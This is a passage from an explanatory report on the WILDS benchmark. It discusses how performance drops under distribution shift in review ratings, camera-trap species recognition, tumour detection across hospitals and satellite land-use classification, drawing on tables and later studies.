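Such masking occurs in the Amazon reviews. The team trained a model on reviews of books, films and television, household goods and electronics, and it correctly predicted the star rating of 75.4% of new reviews in these categories. Its accuracy was nearly the same, 75.2%, on clothing, a category it had never seen. But a model trained on clothing reviews reached 83.0% on the same test, so the shift had lowered accuracy by 7.8 points. On pet supplies, the first model reached 76.8%, higher than in its own categories, but a model trained on pet supplies reached 78.8%.

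In most other categories the team found a smaller gap or none. Some of these had too few reviews to train a strong comparison model, so the team may have missed a real loss. The team also compared a model trained on the four categories with one trained on the same number of book reviews. The more varied training data gave modestly better results in most unseen categories, and raised the result for garden products from 75.5% to 79.7%.

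The passage of time harmed review models even less. A model trained on Amazon reviews from 2000 to 2013 was at most 1.1 points worse on reviews from 2014 to 2018 than a model trained on the later period. With Yelp reviews, the largest loss was about three points, for reviews written in 2018. The Yelp model's 10th-percentile accuracy was also the same, 56.0%, for users in its training set and for unfamiliar users.

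Performance dropped sharply on the protein-binding data from ENCODE, a project that maps the working parts of the genome, but the data were too confounded for a fair benchmark. Some proteins switch genes on or off by attaching to DNA, and where they attach varies by cell type. The task was to predict these places in a new cell type from the DNA sequence and a measurement of how accessible the DNA is in that cell type.

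For a protein called MAX, the model's average precision (a summary of how well it ranks true binding sites above other places) was 68.3 in familiar cell types and 45.0 in liver. A model trained on liver reached only 57.6, so liver is harder even without a shift. Measured against that model, the gap is 12.6 points rather than 23.3. Liver was also the only tissue taken directly from a human body, while the other cell types were lines grown in laboratories for many generations, so the training data may have held too little to prepare a model for liver. The validation data were also a poor guide, because training runs that did better on the validation cell type tended to do worse on liver.

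Koh and colleagues then used each cell type in turn as the test domain. The gap for MAX was no longer significant. It remained large for a second protein, JUND, but results varied widely between training runs. For JUND, models trained and tested on a single cell type averaged 62.4, while models trained on several types and tested on those same types averaged 54.1. The model could not fit all the cell types together even when trained on all of them. It probably needed more capacity or more informative inputs, which a robust training method cannot supply.

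WILDS did not use a numerical cut-off to decide which datasets to include. Clothing reviews lost 7.8 points on the strictest comparison, slightly more than the 7.2 points for molecules, which WILDS includes. It left out the review categories because the losses were inconsistent from one category to the next.

### What selection for large drops means

Koh and colleagues chose the ten WILDS datasets because each shows a substantial drop in performance, so the benchmark cannot be used to estimate how often real shifts do harm. For that, someone would have to sample deployments without knowing the results and count the failures. The rejected datasets cannot provide the estimate either, because Koh and colleagues present them as examples and do not say how many candidates they examined in all. In some of these datasets, realistic changes, such as five more years of reviews or a move from New York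 to California, reduced a standard model's performance very little. Koh and colleagues also cite medical studies that found only small differences in model performance between demographic groups.

The choice of test data probably affects the size of the gaps too. The team picked the test hospital because its slides looked the most unusual, and it rearranged the wheat data so that the test images came from different continents than the training images. These are sensible ways to build a demanding test, but the gaps are likely to be larger than a developer would see at a typical new hospital or a neighbouring farm.

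WILDS lacks some harmful shifts for practical reasons. Commercial speech recognition makes more errors for Black speakers than for white speakers, but the companies' training data are not public, so outsiders cannot build a benchmark from them. Privacy rules and commercial ownership make much educational data unavailable. WILDS also excludes cases where the model changes the data it later receives, as when fraudsters alter their behaviour to evade a detector. Because the benchmark deliberately omits harmless shifts but lacks some harmful ones, it is unclear whether it makes shifts look more or less harmful than they usually are.

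Choosing datasets with large drops helps in comparing training methods, because a method that reduces the harm from a shift has nothing to improve where there is no harm. A developer who wants to know whether performance will drop in a particular deployment has to measure it. Following the wheat experiment, the developer can label several hundred examples from the new setting, swap half of them into the training set in place of old ones, and compare the model trained on this mixed set with the original model on the other half. If the mixed model does no better, the new data may be harder, or the inputs may lack the information the task requires.

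## Species recognition across camera traps

The camera-trap dataset, iWildCam2020-WILDS, contains 203,029 photographs from 323 cameras in several countries. The Wildlife Conservation Society owns the original photographs, which were first used in the iWildCam 2020 machine-learning competition on Kaggle. Because the organizers kept the competition's test set private for reuse, Koh and colleagues made their own splits from the public training data.

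Each photograph has one of 182 labels, including "empty" for frames without an animal. About a third of the photographs are empty because wind or rising heat can trigger a camera. The most common animals are the ocellated turkey (8%), a large forest bird called the great curassow (6%), and the impala (4%). The ten most common labels account for about 69% of the photographs, and the other 172 average less than 0.2% each.

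Koh and colleagues randomly assigned 243 cameras to training, 32 to OOD validation and 48 to the OOD test. For the ID validation and test sets, they set aside the photographs that the training cameras took on certain days. When something moves, a camera often takes several frames within seconds. Splitting by day keeps each burst together, so a model cannot score well on the ID test by memorizing nearly identical training frames.

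The OOD test is easier than some deployments. The team used three quarters of the cameras for training, so most test cameras probably stand in regions where other cameras supplied training photographs. The team also removed test photographs of any species absent from the training set, but a project that moves to a new country will encounter such species. *SatoyamaCT* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of night-time infrared photographs from Japan, argues that a model in real use must detect them as new instead of assigning them to a species from its training set.

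### How a model can learn the place instead of the animal

If one training camera faces a fallen log and mostly photographs peccaries, a model that associates the log with peccaries will do better on that camera's photographs, including those in the in-distribution test set. The association doesn't help at a camera without a log, and it causes mistakes at a camera where ocelots walk past a similar one. Animals can also look different from camera to camera, because a camera close to a trail may show only part of them, and some cameras use infrared at night while others use a white flash.

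A model can therefore raise its ID score by using knowledge of the place, and some of this knowledge is legitimate. If a photograph is blurred, the species that usually visit that camera are a sensible guide to what it shows. No training method can supply this knowledge for a camera the model has never seen, so even a very good method might not close the whole gap between the ID and OOD scores.

Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, studied the problem under tighter control. They picked 20 cameras at random from the American Southwest, a region small enough that its plants and animals are much the same throughout. They trained a classifier on photographs that ten of the cameras took on even-numbered days, then tested it on photographs from odd-numbered days at the same ten cameras and on photographs from nine others. With empty frames removed, the classifier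 mislabeled 19.1% of the photographs from familiar cameras and 41.0% of those from new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so it probably does not explain the difference.

The researchers repeated the experiment with the photographs cropped to hand-drawn boxes around the animals. The error fell to 8.1% at familiar cameras and 19.6% at new ones. Cropping removed most of the background and roughly halved the gap, from 22.0 to 11.4 points. This fits the idea that the classifier relied on the background but does not prove it, because a cropped animal also fills more of the image and is easier to see. The error at new cameras was still more than twice the error at familiar ones, so differences in light, angle and equipment probably matter too.

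Training on more photographs from the same cameras hardly improved accuracy at new cameras. In supplementary experiments on cropped images of the animals, Beery and colleagues used a quarter, half and all of the images from each training camera, and accuracy at new cameras was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4%. Increasing the number of training cameras from two to ten also made little difference. Beery and colleagues expected the gap between training cameras and new ones to narrow with far more than ten cameras. WILDS has 243 training cameras and still shows a large gap, although it also has many more species and covers a much wider area.

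### Why macro F1 and accuracy disagree

For the WILDS baseline, Koh and colleagues used a ResNet-50, a standard image network, pretrained on ImageNet. The ERM results below are averages over three runs.

| Set | Cameras | Photographs | Macro F1 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID validation | training cameras, other days | 7,314 | 48.8 | 82.5 |
| ID test | training cameras, other days | 8,154 | 47.0 | 75.7 |
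| OOD validation | 32 new cameras | 14,961 | 37.4 | 62.7 |
| OOD test | 48 new cameras | 42,791 | 31.0 | 71.6 |

Macro F1 fell by 16.0 points between the ID test and the OOD test, while accuracy fell by only 4.1. Accuracy depends mostly on empty frames and common animals. A model that labeled every photograph in the dataset "empty" would have an accuracy of about 34%. Its macro F1 would be about 0.3 out of 100, because it would score zero on 181 of the 182 classes.

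On the 32 validation cameras, accuracy fell by 19.8 points and macro F1 by 11.4, the reverse of the pattern on the test cameras. The results therefore do not consistently show that new cameras mainly harm the recognition of rare species. Koh and colleagues attribute the reversal partly to the smaller share of empty frames at the validation cameras. Accuracy also differs by 6.8 points between the two ID sets, which come from the same cameras on different days. That is more than the 4.1-point drop on the test cameras, so the small size of that drop may depend heavily on which cameras were in the test set.

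Macro F1 is sensitive to rare species, because each one counts as much as a common species even if all of its photographs come from a single burst. The average also includes only classes present in the evaluation set, so scores on two sets can differ because the sets contain different rare species.

Results from Britain show how large this effect can be. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) tested several models on 20,212 photographs containing 14 species. One model, DeepFaune-UK v1.2, labelled 88.8% of the photographs correctly but had a macro F1 of only 77.8. The test set has only three photographs of muntjac deer and three of red squirrels, each set of three taken in a single burst, and the model got all six wrong. Without those two species, its macro F1 would be 90.8. WILDS has many more species, so each one affects macro F1 less, but many of them are also rare.

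The best metric depends on the task. Accuracy is a reasonable guide for filtering out empty frames and counting common animals if the test cameras have a typical share of empty frames. For a particular endangered species, precision and recall on that species are more informative than overall accuracy or macro F1. It also helps to know how many photographs and separate bursts those figures are based on.

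Some of the errors in both scores come from wrong labels. Some ecologists label every frame in a burst with the same species, even frames the animal has already left, while others label frame by frame. A model that correctly calls one of those vacated frames empty is marked wrong. This limits how high the scores can go, but Koh and colleagues consider the noise equally common in the ID and OOD data, so it should not cause the gap between the two scores.

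The WILDS team relied on the random assignment of cameras and did not run a mixed-to-test comparison. They think the gap in macro F1 is large enough to remain under a stricter check, but they also found substantial variation between cameras and suggested that later researchers run the comparison. In the table, two random draws of new cameras produced macro F1 gaps of 11.4 and 16.0 points, which gives some idea of the uncertainty. The 11.4-point gap is probably a little too small because the team used those cameras, the OOD validation set, to choose the model's settings.

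### Animal detectors and bursts of photographs

Many practitioners first run MegaDetector, a model that draws boxes around animals without naming the species, and then classify only the part of the image inside each box. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019), in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*, proposed this approach for projects in new regions. The detector needs no retraining, and the project labels a smaller set of its own images to train the species classifier.

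The earlier experiment in the American Southwest suggests that this works because finding an animal depends less on the place than identifying its species does. Beery, Van Horn and Perona also trained detectors to draw boxes around animals, and scored them by mean average precision, which combines how many animals a detector finds with how many of its boxes are right. The score was about 77 at familiar cameras and 71 at new ones, a much smaller drop than the classifier's. When they kept only the most confident box from each burst, the score was about 85 at both.

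Bursts also help identify species, because an animal hidden in one frame may be clear in the next. Taking the most confident prediction in each burst reduced the classification error at new cameras from 41.0% to 34.5% on full images and from 19.6% to 15.8% on crops.

The leading entrants in the iWildCam 2020 competition used both MegaDetector and bursts of photographs, but the WILDS baselines use neither. Koh and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out MegaDetector. Its training photographs are not public, which makes controlled experiments difficult. A researcher could not, for example, rule out that the detector had been trained on photographs from a supposedly new camera. Boxes are also expensive to draw, while photographs with only a species label are plentiful, so a method that doesn't need boxes would be useful. The baselines and the metric also treat each photograph in a burst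 separately. Researchers may still submit results that use bursts or a detector, and the leaderboard marks those that use a detector.

These choices make WILDS a cleaner test of training methods but less useful for predicting the performance a conservation project can expect. The macro F1 of 31.0 is for a 2021 baseline that classifies single, uncropped photographs.

### How current models do at new sites

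Newer papers warn about the problem more openly. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), which presents a detector for British mammals, acknowledges that its strong results on held-out images do not show that the detector will work at a new site or with a new camera model. Older classifiers were much less accurate at new locations. Fergus cites an experiment by Schneider and colleagues on photographs from Canadian parks, in which the best of six networks was 95.6% accurate at its training locations and 68.7% elsewhere.

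The best recent results come from two-stage systems whose classifiers start from large pretrained image models. In *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, Fergus (2026) tested four available models on 31,131 photographs from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi. DeepFaune-SSA, which combines MegaDetector with a classifier for 33 African animals or groups of animals, was trained on 52,292 images, none of them from the three test datasets. It was correct on 90.1% of the 27,678 photographs that allow an exact species match, with similar accuracy in desert, savanna and woodland. Two one-stage models, which find and name the animal in a single step, were trained on the same regional data but reached only 55.6% and 54.7%. They failed to find any animal in about a quarter of the photographs.

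Google's SpeciesNet, a worldwide model with more than 2,000 labels, scored 53.0%, mostly because it often did not name a species. It named one in 57% of the photographs and was right in 93.6% of those cases. In another 31.7% of the photographs, it gave a correct but broader label, such as the cattle and antelope family for a buffalo. Fergus counted these labels as errors because they would not trigger an alert for a particular species. Many of them could still be useful to a project that only wants to sort photographs before a person checks them.

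The African comparison favours DeepFaune-SSA. Fergus, who developed the model, tested only animals that match its list of classes and left out empty frames. The test sites were chosen to be new to DeepFaune-SSA, but not necessarily to SpeciesNet. The one-stage models also used lower-resolution images and did not start from the same pretrained classifier, so the results cannot show how much of the improvement comes from using two stages.

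Empty frames do matter, since in the British test DeepFaune-UK v1.2 reported an animal in 29.7% of them, compared with 7.4% for SpeciesNet. The ranking of models also depends heavily on the labels a project needs. When only the exact species counted, DeepFaune-UK v1.2 scored 88.8%, SpeciesNet 59.0%, and DeepFaune, the European model DeepFaune-UK is based on, 56.5%. But DeepFaune has only one label for squirrels and broad groups for birds. When Fergus accepted the correct broad group, DeepFaune rose to 91.4% and SpeciesNet to 73.4%, while DeepFaune-UK v1.2 stayed at 88.8%. Training on British photographs gave DeepFaune-UK more useful labels but did not make it better at recognizing animals.

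Confirming that a site is new can be difficult. Fergus found that 1,039 of the original British test images were exact copies of images in the project's own archive, most of them in the training set. The scores above exclude every burst that contained a copy. On a stricter subset of 1,850 images from contributors whose images included no copies, DeepFaune-UK v1.2 scored 90.5% and DeepFaune scored 89.9% when broad groups counted.

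An average over many sites can hide large differences between cameras. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, applied BioCLIP 2, a general model for identifying organisms, to 546 camera traps without adapting it to any of them. Its accuracy, averaged over species, was above 90% at 161 cameras but between 50% and 80% at 162 others. The test conditions were fairly favorable, since the model was given a list of the species to expect at each camera and images cropped with MegaDetector, and the main results left out species with fewer than ten photographs in a given period.

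Jeon and colleagues also question the emphasis on new cameras. Ecologists often keep a camera in one place for years and need a model that stays accurate there as the vegetation, weather and animals change. WILDS does not test this, because its ID sets come from randomly chosen days throughout each camera's record. Its ID score could therefore overstate how accurate a model will be in a new season, even on the training cameras.

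To imitate long-term use, the team repeatedly retrained BioCLIP 2 on all the labeled photographs a camera had taken so far and tested it on the next period, usually about a month. For the 20 cameras with individually reported results, ordinary retraining reduced average accuracy from 75.8% to 53.2% and lowered it at every camera. Some species had appeared only a few times, and both the animals and the background changed from one period to the next. Retraining only a small part of the network, with a loss function that compensates for rare species, raised the average to 82.2%, but five cameras still had lower accuracy than without retraining.

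## Tumour detection across hospitals

Camelyon17-WILDS tests the same kind of shift as the camera traps, but with five hospitals instead of 323 cameras. Breast cancer often spreads first to nearby lymph nodes, so pathologists examine thin slices of these nodes under a microscope. The model has to decide whether a small patch of a slice contains tumour, and it is tested on slices from a hospital that supplied none of its training data.

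The images come from CAMELYON17, a competition with 1,000 digitized slides from five hospitals in the Netherlands. Entrants had to determine how far the cancer had spread in each patient. Both the training and the test data included slides from all five hospitals, so the competition did not test how well a model works at a new hospital. Koh and colleagues built their dataset from the only 50 slides, ten from each hospital, on which pathologists had outlined the tumours. The other 950 can serve as unlabeled data.

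### From slides to patches

A digitized slide can take up several gigabytes. Koh and colleagues shrank each slide to a quarter of its original width and height and cut it into patches of 96 by 96 pixels, each a little under a tenth of a millimetre across. The label depends only on the central 32 by 32 pixels. A patch is labelled tumour if the pathologists marked any of these pixels as tumour, and normal if they marked none and at least 20% of the centre is normal tissue. The team discarded the remaining patches, whose centres were mostly empty background.

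On all but one slide, normal patches outnumbered tumour patches. The team kept nearly all the tumour patches and sampled the normal ones at random, so that each hospital has equal numbers of both in every split. A model that gives the same answer for every patch therefore scores 50%.

This balancing removes one shortcut. A camera trap's background helps predict the species, but knowing which hospital a patch came from does not help predict whether it contains tumour. The drop at a new hospital is therefore more likely to come from the unfamiliar look of its slides. (The balance holds for each hospital but not for each slide, so a model could still learn that a particular slide is mostly tumour.)

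The table gives the splits and the accuracy of ERM, averaged over ten training runs.

| Set | Hospitals | Slides | Patches | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | three | 30 | 302,436 | – | – |
| ID validation | the same three | the same 30 | 33,560 | 93.2 | 5.2 |
| OOD validation | a fourth | 10 | 34,904 | 84.9 | 3.1 |
| OOD test | a fifth | 10 | 85,054 | 70.3 | 6.4 |

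There is no ID test set, because Koh and colleagues argue that in practice nobody would have labels for only a random sample of a slide's patches. The ID validation set has the same weakness, and its score of 93.2% is probably too high. Its patches come from the training slides, and neighbouring patches overlap by two thirds because the team moved the cutting window only 32 pixels at a time, so many validation patches must show tissue that also appears in training patches. A test on new slides from the three training hospitals would be a fairer comparison.

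### Why the same tissue looks different

Unstained tissue is almost transparent, so laboratories dye it, usually with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E). Haematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue or purple, and eosin turns most other structures pink. Laboratories use different dyes and procedures, so similar tissue may be pale pink at one hospital and deep purple at another. Scanners add differences in colour, sharpness and image compression.

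Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) report in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* that slides from three of the five hospitals were scanned on the same 3DHistech model, those from the fourth on a Hamamatsu scanner, and those from the fifth on a Philips scanner. Holding out either of the last two hospitals therefore changes the scanner as well as the stain.

Some hospitals also see older or sicker patients, and some types of cancer are more common in some places than in others. Koh and colleagues still consider staining the main source of variation in this dataset, based on work by Tellez and colleagues (2019).

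### Ten runs with very different results

For the baseline, Koh and colleagues trained a DenseNet-121, a standard image network, from scratch ten times. The runs used the same data and settings and differed only in the random seed, which determines things such as the network's initial weights and the order of the training examples.

A standard deviation of 6.4 points means that accuracy at the test hospital varied widely between runs. If the results follow a bell curve, about one run in three has an accuracy below 64% or above 77%. A developer who trains a single model could get either result by chance. Accuracy at the validation hospital varied much less, so the developer cannot use it to tell which result they got.

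Researchers call this problem underspecification. Many models fit the available data about equally well but behave differently on new data. For example, one run might rely more on the shape of the nuclei and another on their colour. Both cues could work at the training hospitals, while only shape still works when the stain changes. This explanation is plausible, but the WILDS experiments did not examine which cues each run used.

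Part of the contrast between the two hospitals comes from model selection. For each run, the team kept the network from the point in training where accuracy at the validation hospital was highest, which raises the validation scores and makes them more alike. Selecting this way still gave better test results than selecting by patches from the training hospitals. Koh and colleagues conclude that some models do well at familiar hospitals and the new one, but that researchers cannot reliably identify them from the training and validation data. Because of the spread between runs, they ask for ten runs per submission on this dataset instead of the usual three. Training methods that use the hospital labels did not solve the problem either.

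Vadlamani, Chang and colleagues (2026) found a similar drop when they trained a DenseNet-121 on Camelyon17-WILDS for a study of statistical estimation, *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference*. The model's accuracy was 96.6% in distribution, and 78.7% and 67.3% at the two held-out hospitals. The 67.3% is within one standard deviation of the 70.3% in the WILDS paper.

In the re-run, the model's predictions put the share of patches with tumour at the held-out hospitals at 33.9%, when the true share was 50%. The model therefore probably missed tumours more often than it raised false alarms, and a missed tumour is usually the more dangerous mistake.

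### Adding one slide from the new hospital

Koh and colleagues tested whether the slides from the test hospital were harder to read. They moved one of its ten slides, chosen at random, into the training set and tested on the other nine. Average accuracy on those nine was 82.9%, compared with 71.0% for models trained without the extra slide. As with the wheat images, this comparison rules out difficulty as the cause of the 11.9-point difference. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because there were ten runs for each condition.

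The improvement is striking because the slide held only about 6% of the test patches, roughly 5,000, which made up less than 2% of the enlarged training set. But one slide captures only a little of the variation in tissue at the new hospital. A model trained on as many slides from the test hospital as from each training hospital would probably do better than 82.9%, so the shift probably lowers accuracy by more than 11.9 points. The team moved only one slide because it needed the rest to measure accuracy reliably.

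The runs varied more with the extra slide, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points compared with 6.3 without it. A hospital that adds one of its own slides to the training data can expect a better model on average, but it would still have to test the particular model it gets.

Labels from the new hospital are also useful without retraining the whole network. Vadlamani and colleagues estimated the share of patches with tumour at the held-out hospitals. They used 100 labeled patches to fit a correction to the old model's predictions, and combined the corrected predictions with the labels. The squared error of the estimate was about 28% lower than with the labels alone, compared with about 16% lower for an existing method that used the uncorrected predictions. The correction improves the estimate of the overall share, but this does not show that the diagnosis of any single patch is reliable.

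### Stain augmentation and normalization

Pathology researchers have two main ways to deal with differences in colour. In stain augmentation, they randomly alter the colours of the training images so that the network learns not to depend on particular shades. In stain normalization, they convert images from different laboratories to a common colour standard. Augmentation affects only training, but a hospital that relies on normalization has to convert each new slide as well.

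Koh and colleagues cite a finding by Tellez and colleagues that stain augmentation can close the performance gap between familiar and new hospitals on a similar dataset made from the same slides. That dataset's training patches came from one hospital, and its test patches included some from the other four. The finding is good evidence that colour causes much of the drop, although changing the colours of training images may also prepare a network for differences between scanners.

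Koh and colleagues wanted to know whether a general method could learn from three hospitals that colour is unreliable, without a developer building that knowledge in, so they planned two leaderboard tracks. The first excludes both colour-specific techniques, such as colour augmentation, and networks pretrained on other data. The second allows them. The 70.3% baseline follows the first track's rules, so it probably understates what a pathology team would achieve with its usual tools.

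Stain augmentation does not always work as well as it did for Tellez and colleagues. In *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI models*, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) trained four types of network on Camelyon17 with the WILDS split (though they describe four training hospitals, and WILDS has three). A language-model agent examined each network and recommended augmentations for differences in staining and tissue preparation. Retraining with these augmentations recovered at most 15% of the accuracy lost at the new hospital, and a generic augmentation method did worse. The results of the two studies are not directly comparable because they used different networks and augmentations. Still, a developer should not assume that changing the colours will be enough.

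In Kuhn and Buettner's experiments, the shift reduced the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) by only 7% on average. AUROC is the probability that a model gives a random tumour patch a higher score than a random normal one. If all patches from a new hospital score too low, the ranking can stay good while many tumours fall below the detection threshold, so a large drop in accuracy can accompany a small drop in AUROC. The low tumour estimate in the 2026 re-run fits this pattern. Where this happens, adjusting the threshold with a few labels from the new hospital might recover some of the lost accuracy.

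### Do large pathology models still encode the hospital?

Much recent work in pathology uses foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many slides, usually without diagnostic labels. They turn each patch into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a developer trains a small classifier on the embeddings for a particular task. The largest were trained on millions of slides, so their training data includes far more variation in staining than that of a DenseNet trained on 30.

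Pathology foundation models still encode which hospital an image came from. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten models on 2,000 patches from five medical centres and five types of cancer. For each patch, they found the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings. Their robustness index is the number of these neighbours with the same cancer type divided by the number from the same centre, both summed over all patches. Only one model, Virchow2, scored above 1, at 1.2. A simple classifier using embeddings from Phikon-v2, which scored 0.74, could identify the medical centre with 99.3% accuracy but the cancer type with only 83.0%.

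Hospital information in an embedding does harm only if the classifier uses it, and de Jong and colleagues found that it contributed to errors. When a patch's nearest neighbours led to the wrong cancer type, those neighbours came from the patch's own centre more often than chance would predict. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest misleading neighbours came from the same centre, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

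*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 20 models and 34 medical centres with a benchmark called PathoROB. All 20 models had robustness deficits. Correcting the images or embeddings afterwards reduced the resulting errors but did not eliminate them. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute involved in the study, reports that the hospital could be identified from the embeddings with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it had learned to associate that hospital with healthy tissue. Camelyon17-WILDS cannot be used to detect this kind of error, because each of its hospitals has equal numbers of tumour and normal patches. PathoROB's creators include staff of Aignostics, which sells pathology AI and uses the benchmark to promote its own model.

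PathoROB includes patches from the five CAMELYON hospitals. Its version of the index counts only neighbours that share either a patch's class or its hospital, but not both, and gives the proportion that share its class. The score ranges from 0, when all of these neighbours share the patch's hospital, to 1, when they all share its class. Filiot and colleagues at the company Waiv measured ten models on these patches before and after further training meant to make the models less sensitive to stains and scanners. The table shows six of the models.

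| Model | Index before | Index after |
|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.011 | 0.244 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.019 | 0.702 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.382 | 0.872 |
| UNI2-h | 0.544 | 0.901 |
| Virchow2 | 0.799 | 0.935 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.862 | 0.926 |

The choice of model matters. When Filiot and colleagues grouped Phikon-v2's original embeddings by similarity, the groups partly matched the hospitals and did not match tumour status at all. After the further training, which used no slides from these hospitals, the groups matched tumour status and no longer matched the hospitals.

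The original embeddings also give some reason to doubt that staining is the main difference between hospitals. The three hospitals with the same type of scanner formed a single cluster, while the other two each formed their own. Staining alone would give no reason to expect clusters that match scanner type. However, the three hospitals may share more than a scanner type, and the differences that separate hospitals in one model's embeddings may not be the ones that lower another model's accuracy.

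*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that Waiv has released two of the retrained models but not the training recipe, and offers an open alternative. It uses images of the same tissue under ten stains and five scanners. The training pulls the embedding of a patch with one combination of stain and scanner towards that of the same spot in a second combination, and pushes it away from those of other spots in that second combination. The matching patch and the others share the same stain and scanner, so recognizing the stain or scanner doesn't help to identify the match. The average index rose for all seven models tested, with the largest gains on the CAMELYON patches.

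These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the team used PathoROB both to decide when to stop training and to report the result. A higher index also does not guarantee more correct diagnoses. Across PathoROB's three datasets, the models' accuracy at recognizing the biological class from similar patches changed by no more than half a percentage point. However, that test does not hold out a hospital, so it could miss an improvement at new hospitals.

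*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models* found more encouraging results when it tested seven models on soft tissue tumours with controlled changes of stain and scanner. Several foundation models performed well despite these changes, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied staining. This is consistent with WILDS, where a single extra slide improved performance.

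### How close the test is to clinical use

The equal class sizes make accuracy easy to interpret, but it doesn't show how many false alarms a model would raise where tumour is rarer. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of tumour patches and 90% of normal ones. In a balanced test, nine out of ten patches it flags contain tumour. If only one patch in 100 contains tumour, then out of 10,000 patches the model flags 90 of the 100 with tumour and 990 of the 9,900 without, so only about one flagged patch in 12 contains tumour.

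Pathologists also diagnose patients, whereas the benchmark scores individual patches. A model that misses 30% of the patches in a large tumour will still find the tumour, but one that misses a metastasis only three patches wide may get the whole slide wrong. Patch accuracy gives much more weight to the large tumour because it contains more patches. A few false alarms on each healthy slide barely affect patch accuracy, but they could send every slide to a pathologist for review. Slide-level measures exist, but Koh and colleagues chose patches to keep the task manageable for machine-learning researchers.

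The same gap remains in tests of foundation models. *HERO* (2026), which introduces a new pathology model, notes that current robustness evaluations use patches, and that the field still lacks slide-level tests of real clinical predictions across institutions. Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) write in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology models* that staining also remains a major barrier to deployment. Their protocol simulates measured changes in staining, so a developer can link a loss of performance to a specific property of the stain.

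Koh and colleagues warn that testing at one independent hospital, the gold standard in medical AI, may not be enough. Accuracy was about 85% at their validation hospital and about 70% at their test hospital, which they picked for its unusual-looking slides, so a developer who had tested at only one would have misjudged accuracy at the other. Each figure is based on only ten slides, although these supply thousands of patches. All five hospitals are in the Netherlands, so neither figure shows how accurate the model would be in a country with different patients and laboratory practices.

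## Satellite images across years, regions and countries

The two satellite datasets in WILDS each combine two kinds of distribution shift. The test images come from later years or from countries absent from the training data, and the score depends on the region or type of area where the model does worst.

In FMoW-WILDS, the model classifies a single colour satellite image as one of 62 kinds of building or land use, such as a shopping mall, a road bridge or multi-unit housing. The images come from Functional Map of the World, a collection of more than a million images from over 200 countries that Christie and colleagues published in 2018. The original task supplied several images of each place, taken at different times. Koh and colleagues simplified this by treating each image as a separate example and shrinking all of them to 224 by 224 pixels, although some originals are thousands of pixels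 wide.

The 76,863 training images date from 2002 to 2013. The OOD validation set has 19,915 images from 2013 to 2016, and the OOD test set has 22,108 from 2016 onwards. The WILDS paper gives the last period as 2016–2018, but the latest images in the dataset date from 2017. An ID test set of 11,327 images covers the same years as the training set. Training and test images never show the same location, so a model cannot score well by memorizing particular buildings.

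Every set includes images from Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania, and the main metric is accuracy in the region where the model is least accurate. A few images belong to a sixth category called "Other". According to *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026), a paper on reweighting training data, the WILDS evaluator leaves this category out of worst-region accuracy but counts every image in overall accuracy.

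### The drop in Africa

The baseline is a DenseNet-121 pretrained on ImageNet and trained with ERM. The table shows its accuracy in each region, averaged over three runs.

| Region | 2002–2013 (%) | 2016 onwards (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 69.1 | 32.3 | −36.8 |
| Oceania | 69.9 | 59.1 | −10.8 |
| Americas | 61.4 | 55.7 | −5.7 |
| Asia | 58.9 | 55.4 | −3.5 |
| Europe | 58.4 | 55.6 | −2.8 |
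| All images | 59.7 | 53.0 | −6.7 |

On held-out images from the training years, Africa had the second-highest accuracy of the five regions, so a developer comparing regions on those images would have had no reason to worry about it. On the later images, accuracy in Africa was more than 20 points below that of any other region.

The average score fell by 6.7 points to 53.0%, but the score for Africa was far lower, at 32.3%. Every other region scored above the average, so much of the fall came from Africa. These figures imply that Africa supplies roughly a tenth of the later test images, or more than 2,000, which is too many for chance to explain its low score.

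*Accuracy on the Line* (2021), a study of how ID and OOD accuracy are related, found that the models it tested on this dataset generally did worst on Africa, as the DenseNet did.

Koh and colleagues report that worst-region accuracy fell by 26.0 points, from 58.3% on the earlier images to 32.3% on the later ones. The worst region was Europe or Asia on the earlier images, depending on the run, and Africa on the later ones. Accuracy within Africa fell by 36.8 points.

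### How much of the drop comes from the training data

To check whether the later images were simply harder to classify, Koh and colleagues trained a second model on the same number of images, half from 2002–2013 and half from 2013–2018. They then tested both models on the same later images.

| Training images | Average accuracy (%) | Accuracy on 2017 images (%) | Worst-region accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
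| 2002–2013 only | 53.0 | 48.1 | 32.3 |
| Half from each period | 57.4 | 54.3 | 48.6 |

In this mixed-to-test comparison, changing the training images accounts for 16.3 points (48.6 − 32.3) of the 26.0-point drop, or about 63%. The other 9.7 points are the gap between the mixed model's 48.6% and the first model's 58.3% on earlier images. As with the wheat images, this gap probably reflects harder test images, at least in part.

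The mixed model's accuracy in Africa is at least 48.6%, its score in its worst region. The training data therefore accounts for at least 16.3 points of the 36.8-point drop in Africa, leaving at most 20.5 points to other causes.

The result doesn't show what the older training images lacked. The second model was trained on images of newer buildings, taken by newer satellites, with a more recent mix of land uses, and the number of African images in its training set may also have changed. Adding only recent African images, or only recent images of certain classes, could separate these possibilities. The result also doesn't show how much a small update would help, because half the training set is about 38,000 labelled images, far more than the single slide that improved the tumour model.

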